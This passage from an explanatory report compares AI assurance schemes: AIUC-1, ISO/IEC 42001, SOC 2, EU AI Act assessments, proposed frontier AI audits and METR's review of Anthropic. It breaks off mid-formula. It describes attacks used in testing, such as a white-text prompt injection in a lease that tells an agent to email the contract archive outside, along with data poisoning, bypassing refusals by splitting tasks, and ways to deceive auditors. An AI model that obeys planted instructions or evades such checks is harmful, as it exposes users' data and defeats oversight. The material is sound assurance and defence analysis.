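One of the clearest advantages of AIUC-1 is that its checks are more frequent. Larkfield's first ISO/IEC 27001 surveillance audit came eleven months after it was certified. If it had received an AIUC-1 certificate on the same day, it would have gone through three rounds of tests by then. More frequent testing matters for a product whose model may change between yearly audits.

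It is less clear how a bad result in one of those rounds affects the certificate. The unsigned briefing site stateofai.pages.dev describes the quarterly tests as a condition of the certificate's validity. Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest retest.

Sensiba also describes quarterly updates to the standard, and the one for early 2026 added controls on agents' identities and permissions and on the connections between agents and outside tools. Frequent updates suit a fast-changing field, but two vendors certified six months apart may have met different requirements, so a buyer needs to know the version of the standard as well as the certification date.

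### What the tests cover

AIUC, which owns the AIUC-1 scheme, gives its fullest public account of the scheme in *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. One AIUC-1 control calls for adversarial testing. Others call for external tests of harmful output, answers outside the agent's intended scope, customer-defined risks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and tool calls (the commands an agent uses to act on other software).

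AIUC illustrates how these fit with the other controls using the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The vendor first shows the auditor the payment tool's configuration, the transaction limits and the records kept of each call. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its remit. If the agent pays a $5,000 refund when its limit is $100, either the configuration file was wrong or the software did not apply it, and an auditor who had read only the file would have missed the second possibility.

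For Larkfield's agent, the tester might upload a lease containing an instruction in white text for the model to email every contract in the archive to an outside address. The tester might also ask for notice under a clause that does not exist. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company has to think of these attacks itself.

The standard does not require some safeguards that a cautious buyer might expect. In AIUC's own mapping, the controls on detecting and reviewing high-risk outputs and on mechanisms for human intervention are optional, and human approval of sensitive tool calls is a supplement. Larkfield could apparently certify an agent that sends legal notices without a lawyer's approval if its other safeguards satisfied the auditor. Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society domains, and he advises buyers to find out what testing supported them.

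One example is UiPath, which sells software for automating office work. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* covers its document-extraction software, its Agents and its Autopilot assistant. Schellman audited the policies, safeguards and technical controls. Outside evaluators tested the products across more than 2,000 scenarios covering hallucinations, misuse of tools, data leaks, prompt injection and inappropriate content. UiPath received the certificate in March 2026 and reports that the tests continue each quarter.

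The two thousand scenarios cover three products and five kinds of risk, which would be about 130 scenarios per risk for each product if the evaluators had divided them evenly. An attacker can try more variations of a single prompt injection than that in an hour, and how much a large number of passed tests can show depends on how the testers chose them. The totals are also hard to compare between companies, because one might count ten wordings of the same attack as ten scenarios and another might count them as one. In November 2025, UiPath described the scheme as using more than 1,000 scenarios, while Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, mentions "thousands" derived from real incidents.

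UiPath's account gives the number of scenarios and the risks, but not how many scenarios the agent failed, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate. AIUC's submission recommends that an assessment record its acceptance criteria, findings, repairs and retests, but it sets no common pass mark. A sensible pass mark would differ by type of failure, since minor factual errors in 1 per cent of answers may be tolerable, but handing over the archive in 1 per cent of attacks is not.

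The detailed results also don't become public automatically. The Cloud Security Alliance has agreed to include AIUC-1 certificates in its public STAR Registry, which lets a buyer confirm that a certificate exists. The buyer has to ask the vendor for the audit report and the latest test results. Schellman reports that the process showed UiPath where its agents needed further safeguards, so the tests evidently produce useful findings. A UiPath customer would want to see a list of those gaps and the date on which UiPath dealt with each one.

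### Who accredits the auditor

AIUC divides the work between itself and the auditor. The auditor may not help with preparation, according to an AWS Marketplace listing by a firm that sells such help, and Schellman describes itself as an assessor only. AIUC's own staff, however, help to close the gaps, test whether the result withstands attack, and issue the certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bans consultancy, so an ISO certifier could not combine these roles.

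AIUC also accredits the auditors, as Zeltser points out. For ISO/IEC 42001, ANAB assesses Schellman under international rules that neither Schellman nor its clients wrote. ANAB's accreditation does not cover Schellman's AIUC-1 work, though a buyer who sees both logos on one page could easily assume it does. In February 2026, Schellman was the only accredited AIUC-1 auditor. Sensiba first held provisional accreditation and announced full accreditation in November (Sensiba, 2026). The certifier LRQA has also partnered with the scheme.

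These firms have reputations and other accreditations to protect, which is some safeguard against careless work. But an auditor that thought AIUC's tests were too easy would have to criticise the company that lets it sell these audits. As in ISO certification, the vendor also chooses and pays the auditor. Schellman audits UiPath for both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, which saves duplicated work but also means Schellman would lose more business if UiPath left.

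UiPath also helped to write the standard. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani called the company a "founding technical contributor" four months before it received its certificate. Companies often help to write standards they later have to meet, as Oracle did with ISO/IEC 42001, and a company that runs agents for large customers probably knows better than most how agents fail. But national standards bodies vote on the text of ISO standards, whereas AIUC decides what goes into AIUC-1.

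### Whether insurance aligns the incentives

AIUC sells insurance for AI agents, and companies qualify for it by having their agents certified. AIUC's founders argue that this answers the conflict-of-interest objection, because AIUC pays if it certifies a weak agent that then causes a loss. An ordinary certification body would only damage its reputation, perhaps slightly.

Zeltser reports the opposing view of Zack Korman, who argues that a company has a conflict of interest at every step if it writes the framework, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt and the ratings became inflated. The founders could fairly reply that rating agencies did not promise to cover the losses. Covering losses gives an insurer a motive to judge risks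 accurately, but it does not ensure that the insurer will. The bond insurers Ambac and MBIA guaranteed mortgage-backed securities before the crisis and lost enormous sums because they had judged them badly.

The strength of the motive depends on how much of the loss AIUC keeps. Take some invented figures. AIUC earns $60,000 a year in fees and commission from a vendor, and its tests suggest a 5 per cent chance of a $2 million claim. If AIUC carries the whole loss, the expected cost is:

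0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000.

AIUC would lose an average of $40,000 a year by certifying the agent on these terms, so it should refuse or insist on repairs. If other insurers cover nine-tenths of the loss, AIUC's expected cost falls to $10,000 and certifying the agent becomes profitable.

PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* says the insurance comes through Lloyd's of London, a market in which groups of investors take on risks, and concludes that the auditor has a financial stake in the result. That seems wrong, because the auditor is Schellman or Sensiba, and neither pays claims under the insurance. If Lloyd's investors carry most of the loss, AIUC also has less at stake. Those investors would then have good reason to inspect AIUC's tests to protect themselves, but a buyer would not see what they found.

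Even an insurer that keeps the whole loss can charge more instead. In the example, AIUC could raise its premium by $50,000 and certify the same agent at a profit. An insurer needs an accurate estimate of the risk, while the buyer needs the risk to be low. Neely argues that "the premium becomes the audit" because a price with exclusions disciplines a vendor faster than a framework document does. This may be true for the vendor, who sees the premium, but Larkfield's customers see a certificate that looks the same whether the insurance behind it was cheap or expensive.

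A vendor may also take the certificate without the insurance, and the insurance may exclude the failure that a customer fears most. Someone whose confidential contract the agent leaks has no policy and may be unable to prove a loss, so AIUC might pay nothing. Insurance therefore gives AIUC a reason to test carefully where it expects large, provable claims and would bear a good share of the losses itself. The objection still holds in other cases. AIUC could weaken it further by publishing the share of losses it retains, its claims record and the failure rates of certified agents.

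AIUC openly acknowledges some of this in its submission. It discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance, says that certification does not guarantee safety, and warns that reliance on a few providers or test methods can produce "correlated false confidence". It also tells financial institutions to assess an agent as configured in their own systems, whatever certificates the vendor holds. Marketing for the scheme makes stronger claims. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers to help companies demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for real use.

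### The partnership with the AICPA

On 19 October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose rules govern SOC 2 reports, announced a joint certification with AIUC that combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The accounting firm EisnerAmper, whose partners helped to develop the certification, described it as a joint venture in a statement carried by Targeted News Service.

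The combination makes sense because SOC 2 leaves out most of what is specific to agents, and an agent's resistance to prompt injection hardly matters if an attacker can log in to Larkfield's servers. But calling it "comprehensive" goes too far. Zeltser considers the combination incomplete without ISO/IEC 42001, because AIUC-1 concerns the agent and a SOC 2 report does not assess how the company manages its AI.

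AIUC gains a partner with long experience of supervising auditors. Accountants who issue SOC 2 reports answer to licensing boards and have their work reviewed by other firms, while AIUC's accreditation has no comparable oversight. The benefit to buyers will depend on how much say the AICPA has over the agent tests and on whether the joint report lists failures, as a SOC 2 type 2 report lists exceptions. If the report lists them, Larkfield's customers could see which attacks succeeded.

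The SOC 2 half of the certification may soon change, because the AICPA has published a draft revision of the criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Vendors are getting certified without waiting for the revision. On 18 November, the accounting-software company BlackLine announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn an AIUC-1 certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Fieldguide had been the first for audit and advisory work, and UiPath the first for enterprise automation.

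### When the EU AI Act requires an outside assessor

Companies choose AIUC-1 because customers ask for it. Under the EU AI Act, a provider may not sell a high-risk AI system in the European Union until it has passed a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers carry out most of these assessments themselves, and independent organisations called notified bodies carry out the rest. Member states, rather than a private scheme owner, designate and supervise these bodies, which may not advise the providers they assess.

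Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Only systems in the first area, biometrics, can require assessment by a notified body under Annex VII. That area covers remote identification of people, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition, where the law allows these uses. A provider may still assess its own system if it has fully applied European harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements. If these do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use Annex VII.

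For AI in products such as medical devices, the product's own safety law determines whether a notified body takes part. If one does, it has several of the same powers to see data and test the system.

### Assessment under Annex VII

Fernhill, another invented company, makes a camera system that compares faces in a football crowd with a list of banned supporters. Fernhill applies to a single notified body, submitting the product's technical documentation and a description of its own quality management system.

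The notified body first assesses the quality management system. Article 17 of the Act specifies what the system must cover, including design control, testing, data management, risk management and the reporting of serious incidents. This assessment resembles an ISO audit, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace it. The European standards bodies chose to write a separate standard for Article 17.

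The second part concerns the camera system itself. The notified body examines the technical documentation, in which Fernhill must explain how it designed, trained and tested the system and how accurate the system is for different groups of people. The assessors can have full access to the training, validation and test data where they need it. In an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, Fernhill could have asked to withhold such data.

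If the documents leave doubts, the notified body can demand more evidence or further tests. If Fernhill's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. For example, if Fernhill measured accuracy on passport-style photographs, the assessors might run the system on footage of a crowd on a wet evening, with half the people wearing scarves. If every other reasonable means has failed, they can also obtain access to the trained model and its parameters, but the provider's trade secrets remain legally protected.

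The notified body then issues a certificate or refuses one, giving detailed reasons. If the system fails because of its training data, Fernhill must retrain it before applying again, which costs much more than amending a procedure. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, and the notified body can renew it after a reassessment. If Fernhill later makes a change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose, the same notified body must approve it.

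The notified body continues to audit Fernhill periodically after issuing the certificate. During these audits, it can enter the premises where Fernhill designs and tests its systems, and it may run new tests on a certified system. Annex VII does not set the interval between audits. Compared with AIUC-1, the assessors have wider access to data and models and are more independent of the provider, but they do not have to attack the system every three months, and they need not attack it at all if the provider's own tests satisfy them.

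If the police, immigration authorities or EU institutions will use such a biometric system, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body, so Fernhill could not choose its assessor.

### Self-assessment under Annex VI

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows Annex VI without any outsider taking part. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, that its technical documentation shows compliance with the Act's requirements, and that its design process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database.

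The ranking software has to meet the same technical requirements as the camera system, but the company can sell it without outside approval of its assessment. The CE mark looks similar on both, except that a notified body's identification number appears beside it if one took part in the assessment. An employer will not find this number on recruitment software, however good the product is.

The legislators limited outside assessment partly because certifiers had little experience with AI of this kind, and the modest entry requirements for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors suggest their concern was reasonable. Providers who make a false declaration still risk penalties. They must keep their documentation for ten years, national authorities can inspect it, and fines for breaching providers' duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever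 is lower). But the authorities generally inspect the documentation after the product is on sale, often in response to a complaint, and an applicant whom faulty software has ranked last may never know there is a reason to complain.

### Article 15 and the dates

Article 15 applies to every high-risk system, whichever assessment route the provider follows. These systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. The cybersecurity requirement includes resisting attempts by unauthorised people to change a system's use, output or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

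Unlike the clauses and controls of ISO/IEC 42001, the article names attacks specific to AI. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect and respond to:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data;
- model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with a pre-trained component;
- inputs designed to make the model err, such as a patterned scarf that defeats Fernhill's cameras;
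- attacks on confidentiality, such as extracting personal data from the model;
- exploitation of flaws in the model.

Article 15 does not name prompt injection, though prompt injection fits the third description well. It also sets no maximum success rate for attacks. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the risks and circumstances, so Fernhill proposes a level of protection and the notified body judges it. For recruitment software, the provider both proposes the level and judges it. Harmonised standards can supply more precise tests, and a certificate under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme can create a presumption that a system meets the article's cybersecurity requirements.

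Providers of high-risk systems do not yet have to meet any of these requirements. The 2024 Act set the start date as 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that European Parliament and Council negotiators agreed on in May 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Fernhill therefore has about a year before it needs an Annex VII certificate for a new system. The requirements generally apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, so Fernhill has a reason to start selling its current model before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

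## Reviews and audits proposed for frontier AI developers

A notified body under the EU AI Act examines a single high-risk product, such as Fernhill's cameras. At a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, much of the risk lies outside any one product. It may come from a model that only employees use, from the servers that store the model weights, or from a hurried decision to release a model. Researchers have proposed outside reviews designed for these companies, and one non-profit has carried out something similar at Anthropic.

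### Reviewing a developer against its own safety framework

By May 2025, twelve companies had published a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company follows its framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent reviewer check. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, have committed to commissioning such reviews.

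The review covers compliance only. Suppose Tarnbrook, the invented company that trains models, promises in its framework to test every new model for its usefulness in cyberattacks before release. The reviewer checks whether Tarnbrook ran the test on time. A separate adequacy review would judge whether the test was hard enough. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a company that sets itself modest criteria will meet them easily.

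Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer. They rate the Big Four accounting firms highly for risk management, compliance work, reputation and handling confidential information, but these firms know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, know the models well but had never conducted a compliance review. The paper therefore suggests, as one option, that a Big Four firm lead the review and subcontract an evaluation firm. Consultancies, law firms, security auditors and specialist AI auditors could also take part.

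What a reviewer can find out depends on what the company lets it see. Organisation charts and board minutes would show who at Tarnbrook is supposed to approve a release. Internal reports and approval emails would show whether that person did so, and interviews might reveal that she approved it without reading the test results. With access to logs and the model itself, the reviewer could also check those results. Each increase in access makes the findings firmer but exposes more of Tarnbrook's secrets.

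The simplest way to grade the company is to mark each commitment in the framework as compliant, partly compliant or noncompliant. This works badly for vague commitments because a company can hardly violate them. For example, Anthropic's 2025 framework said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. The alternative is to translate each commitment into controls. The controls for keeping a safety case (a documented argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after the model's release might include two named people who monitor it, a quarterly review of threats, and a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls, and the company learns which of those failed.

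This method resembles a SOC 2 examination, and frontier developers already use control-based audits for other purposes. Homewood and colleagues also draw on ISO standards for safeguards on the reviewers, such as vetting them and logging the files they read. They cite Anthropic's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as a sign that a frontier developer can let outsiders examine its security.

They are more cautious about how ISO and SOC 2 results reach the public. A developer could likewise advertise that it had passed a compliance review and show the report only under a confidentiality agreement. The public would then gain little assurance, and the developer would have less reason to fix what the reviewer found. A summary written by the reviewer would be better, though readers might still suspect that the developer had left out the worst findings.

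The proposal comes in three versions. In the minimalist version, a Big Four firm reads high-level documents at a time of the company's choosing, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the comprehensive version, the firm brings in domain experts, uses all the kinds of evidence described above and returns every twelve months. The company publishes a summary and delays certain steps, such as releasing a model, until it complies in key areas. This would be a stronger sanction than an ISO certification body has, since such a body can withhold a certificate but can't delay a product launch. However, the company would decide in advance which areas are "key", and it could reject findings it disagreed with.

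### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader examination. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The paper's authors include several METR employees and AIUC's Rajiv Dattani, whose organisations have an interest in demand for outside assessment.

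The audits would cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or help with biological weapons;
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent that permanently deletes important files;
- information security, including the theft of model weights or customer data and the sabotage of models;
- emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead readers about the rest. At Tarnbrook, auditors might approve the public chatbot and never see a research model with fewer restrictions. They might test a configuration that Tarnbrook changes a week later. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might carry them out when other software splits the work into many small steps. Or Tarnbrook might protect the service its customers use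 but leave the model's weights on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without its safeguards. An ISO certificate with a narrow scope can mislead readers in the same way.

Not every audit can examine everything, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how much evidence the auditors had and what they took on trust.

| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Access | What the auditors still assume | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
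|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several model versions through an interface, some internal documents, key staff | Most of the company's statements are true | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Partial view of how models work inside, samples of training logs, full safety cases, incident records, staff in several departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
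| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Weights of all models, training data, any system, process or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections, unannounced visits, several independent teams | Nobody has found a way to cheat that is unknown to the designers of the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

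In an AAL-1 report, auditors might state that they tested a model for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they might repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the company followed its release procedure. This audit should catch carelessness and selective reporting, but it could miss determined fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

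According to the paper, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. The main difficulty is making sure that auditors have complete information. To rule out deception, they must know that nobody has trained a model in secret or carried the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. They would need reliable accounts of how the company used its computing hardware, rewards for whistleblowers, and cryptographic proofs that still require too much computation for large models. The dates in the table depended on significant investment starting soon after January 2026.

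### Replacing the fixed certificate period

Brundage and colleagues would replace fixed-term certificates, like ISO's three-year ones, with conclusions that hold only under stated conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If a condition changed materially, the certification would automatically be flagged or downgraded until auditors had reviewed the change.

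Suppose auditors conclude in March that Tarnbrook's model gives attackers little useful help, and they limit that conclusion to version 4 with its input filter on and no ability to run code. In April, Tarnbrook lets the model run code on customers' computers. Under the proposal, the March conclusion would cease to be valid that day. An ISO certificate would remain valid, and the certification body's auditors would not examine the change until their next surveillance visit unless the body ordered a short-notice audit.

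How often auditors check each part of the company would depend on how quickly it changes. They would examine governance, safety culture and general security once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would monitor things that can change overnight, such as the model's behaviour and settings, and alert the auditors when they depart from what was approved. One early tool, stampr-AI, sends a model queries from outside to check whether its "fingerprint" has changed. Researchers know much less about detecting changes to the hidden instructions or filters around a model.

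There is good reason to vary the interval. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that assurance about a model decays fastest, because attackers keep finding new techniques. Assurance about access controls and monitoring lasts longer, and assurance about governance lasts longest. They also put major model releases at roughly one every 110 days:

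365 ÷ 110 ≈ 3.3 releases a year.

Annual surveillance audits may be frequent enough to check who can stop a release, but about three major models could come out between audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a developer's internal auditors, who report directly to the board, could carry out more frequent checks. Outsiders would have less reason to trust the results, but internal auditors can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak.

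The main weakness of automatic downgrading is that it depends on which changes count as "material". Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be to matter, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on equivalent thresholds for changes to AI systems. Tarnbrook's certification would hardly ever be in force if every edited instruction triggered a review, but if only a new model did, Tarnbrook could remove the input filter and remain certified.

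### Lessons from other industries

Brundage and colleagues draw lessons from food safety, product testing, safety engineering, aviation, penetration testing and financial auditing. They do not cover ISO management-system audits, but many of the lessons apply to them, and some support using them. They want the competence of AI auditors to be certified, much as accreditation bodies already certify that of product-testing laboratories. Investigators of the Chernobyl disaster found human errors and violations of operating rules as well as a flawed reactor, so it makes sense to audit an organisation's routines along with its technology.

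The collapse of the energy company Enron supports the ISO ban on consultancy. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, so Andersen was checking work it had helped to design. The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the risk of letting companies certify themselves. Boeing approved 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts under authority delegated by the American regulator, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Among the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, 39 per cent reported undue pressure from management.

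Other lessons count against relying on the ISO approach alone. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its systems, goes beyond checking documented requirements and looks for small weaknesses that together give her control of a server. Brundage and colleagues want this kind of testing at the core of audits for security and misuse. They describe ISO/IEC 27001 certification and SOC 2 examinations as mature and widely adopted, but consider outside assessment of model weights and of attacks specific to machine learning far less developed. This is a reason to add to the existing security audits, which are still needed to check, for example, whether former employees can log in.

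The proposal also departs from the ISO rule against advice. Auditors would recommend in their reports how to fix each problem, as penetration testers do. This would save the company time, but it is hard to reconcile with the proposal's strict boundary between auditing and consulting.

| | ISO cycle | Compliance review | Frontier AI audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Management system within a stated scope | Conduct under the company's safety framework | Whole company, including models, hardware and governance |
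| Criteria | Published standard and the company's own rules | Safety framework | Company's claims and policies, law, best practice |
| Access | Documents, interviews and sampled records | Ranges from high-level documents to logs and models | Ranges from use of the model to all weights and systems |
| Chance to correct | After stage 1, and again after stage 2 | Internal review beforehand; possible delay of releases afterwards | Correction of factual errors in the draft, and repairs before publication |
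| Report | Certificate for buyers, confidential report | Ranges from nothing to a detailed public report | Public summary of scope, level and conclusions; full report for the board |
| Repeat interval | Surveillance every year, recertification in the third | Every 12 months in the fuller versions | Once or twice a year, after major events, and continuous monitoring |

Giving a company the chance to correct faults has the same drawback in a frontier AI audit as in an ISO audit. If Tarnbrook repairs a fault before publication, readers may never learn how long it had existed. Brundage and colleagues do propose that auditors document the company's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final record.

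### METR's assessments of Anthropic

METR carried out reviews with internal access in 2026. In the first half of the year, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). In the autumn, it spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangements. From 12 August to 29 October, METR assigned staff equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The effort comes to:

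2.5 people × 11 weeks × 5 days ≈ 138 working days.

Tarnbrook's ISO/IEC 42001 audit would take 17.5 days before adjustments. Anthropic is much larger and would need a longer audit, but METR spent all this time on one question.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, a simpler and broader claim than METR's estimate.

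Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which an ISO certificate does not provide.

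METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, and said that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one private indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

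METR had been more critical of the previous report, from February, concluding in May that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, the report relied on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR thought the sample and questions were too weak to show much about risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report depended heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Unlike an ISO certification body, METR cannot withhold a certificate, so it depends on publication to put pressure on the company.

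METR also depends on developers for access. Several of them give it access and free use of their models, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their criticism to keep such access. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it has at least partly resisted this pressure. The autumn assessment seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 in length and depth. But it covered the pace of research and gives no evidence on whether Anthropic protects its model weights from theft.

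### Cost, confidentiality and the shortage of auditors

A frontier developer can afford the auditors' fees, even at $1 million or more for AAL-2. Staff time may be a greater burden. Homewood and colleagues expect managers to negotiate the terms, lawyers to check documents and engineers to be interviewed, often just as a new model is due. Some of this work is the same however narrow the review, so it weighs most on small companies. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company appoint one person to deal with the reviewers and conduct an internal review first. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower costs, but concede that auditors may need to spend the savings on more thorough tests. They also acknowledge that some start-ups might abandon a product rather than pay for an audit, which is a reason to set the required level according to risk.

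Confidentiality is a more serious objection, because an auditor who can inspect a developer's defences could also leak them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure does not separate auditors from other third parties, so it is weak evidence of how often auditors are to blame. Companies can reduce the risk by making auditors work on site, giving each of them only part of the material, and recording what they open. Auditors may also find weaknesses that a thief could otherwise have exploited. Tests could be run in a sealed computing environment that hides the model from the auditors and the tests from the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

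These measures make it safer to show secrets to an auditor, but they do not determine what the auditor may publish. METR saw the evidence at Anthropic but could not publish most of it. Brundage and colleagues propose having an arbitrator decide disputes over redactions and having the auditor confirm that the public summary is fair. Either step would make it harder for a developer to hide an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret.

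The shortage of auditors will probably take longest to solve. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50. On those figures, two and a half people working on one question at one developer would be 5 to 12 per cent of its staff. Brundage and colleagues think auditors could soon cover most of the industry at the lower levels, but not at the higher ones.

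To address the shortage of auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose combining the large accounting and security firms with small specialist groups, training academic researchers, and accrediting auditors in several grades. Strong demand eventually produced enough laboratories for product testing, which gives some grounds for optimism. However, if governments require audits before there are enough competent auditors, companies may simply buy quick and superficial ones. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want a body that inspects the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. This body would need experienced staff, and at first it would have to recruit them from the same few hundred people.

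## What can be inferred from a passed audit

A buyer who sees that a company is certified might conclude any of four things. The first is that the company has a process, such as a quarterly review of who can log in to its servers. The second is that its staff follow the process. The third is that the process reduces risk, so the company suffers fewer intrusions than it otherwise would. The fourth is that the system resists attack, so a thief who tries to steal a contract will fail.

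None of these claims guarantees the next. In May 2026, Larkfield had a written procedure for quarterly access reviews but a record of only one review. Completing all four reviews would have reduced its risk only if intruders tend to use old accounts. A company that closes every old account can still lose its archive if its model follows instructions hidden in a lease. Conversely, a three-person firm with one careful engineer might resist most attacks but fail stage 1 for lack of documents.

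### Which part of the cycle supports which claim

| Part of the cycle | A process exists | Staff follow it | It reduces risk | The system resists attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Good evidence | A little, from interviews and internal audits | Only that the plan looks sensible | None |
| Remediation before stage 2 | Good evidence, once auditors check it | Little, because the new routine has hardly run | None | None |
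| Stage 2 | Good evidence | Good evidence, within the sample | Some, from the company's own measurements | Very little |
| Corrective action | Good evidence | Depends on what the auditors sample afterwards | Some, if the fault stops recurring | Very little |
| Surveillance | Good evidence for the subjects covered | Good evidence over a longer period | Some, from trends over several years | Very little |
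| Adversarial testing, where a scheme includes it | None | None | Some | Evidence about the attacks tried, on that version |

The claim about risk is hard to support because auditors judge whether a management system is effective mainly against objectives the company set itself. If Larkfield's objective is to review every account each quarter, the auditors can call the system effective without knowing whether the reviews ever stopped anyone.

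A year without an intrusion doesn't show that the controls work either. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of firms like Larkfield suffer a serious intrusion each year without good controls, and that good controls halve the figure. Then 95 per cent of the firms without those controls would also have a year with no serious intrusion. To detect the difference with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level, a researcher would need to follow about 900 firms with the controls and 900 without them for a year, and an audit of one company cannot provide that comparison.

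### What a clean sample shows

Stage 2 gives its best evidence on whether staff follow a process, and that evidence comes from samples. Suppose Larkfield has 200 access records, of which 10 are defective, and an auditor picks 10 at random. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works for any others. If N is the number of records, D the number of defective ones and n the size of the sample, the chance that the sample contains no defect is

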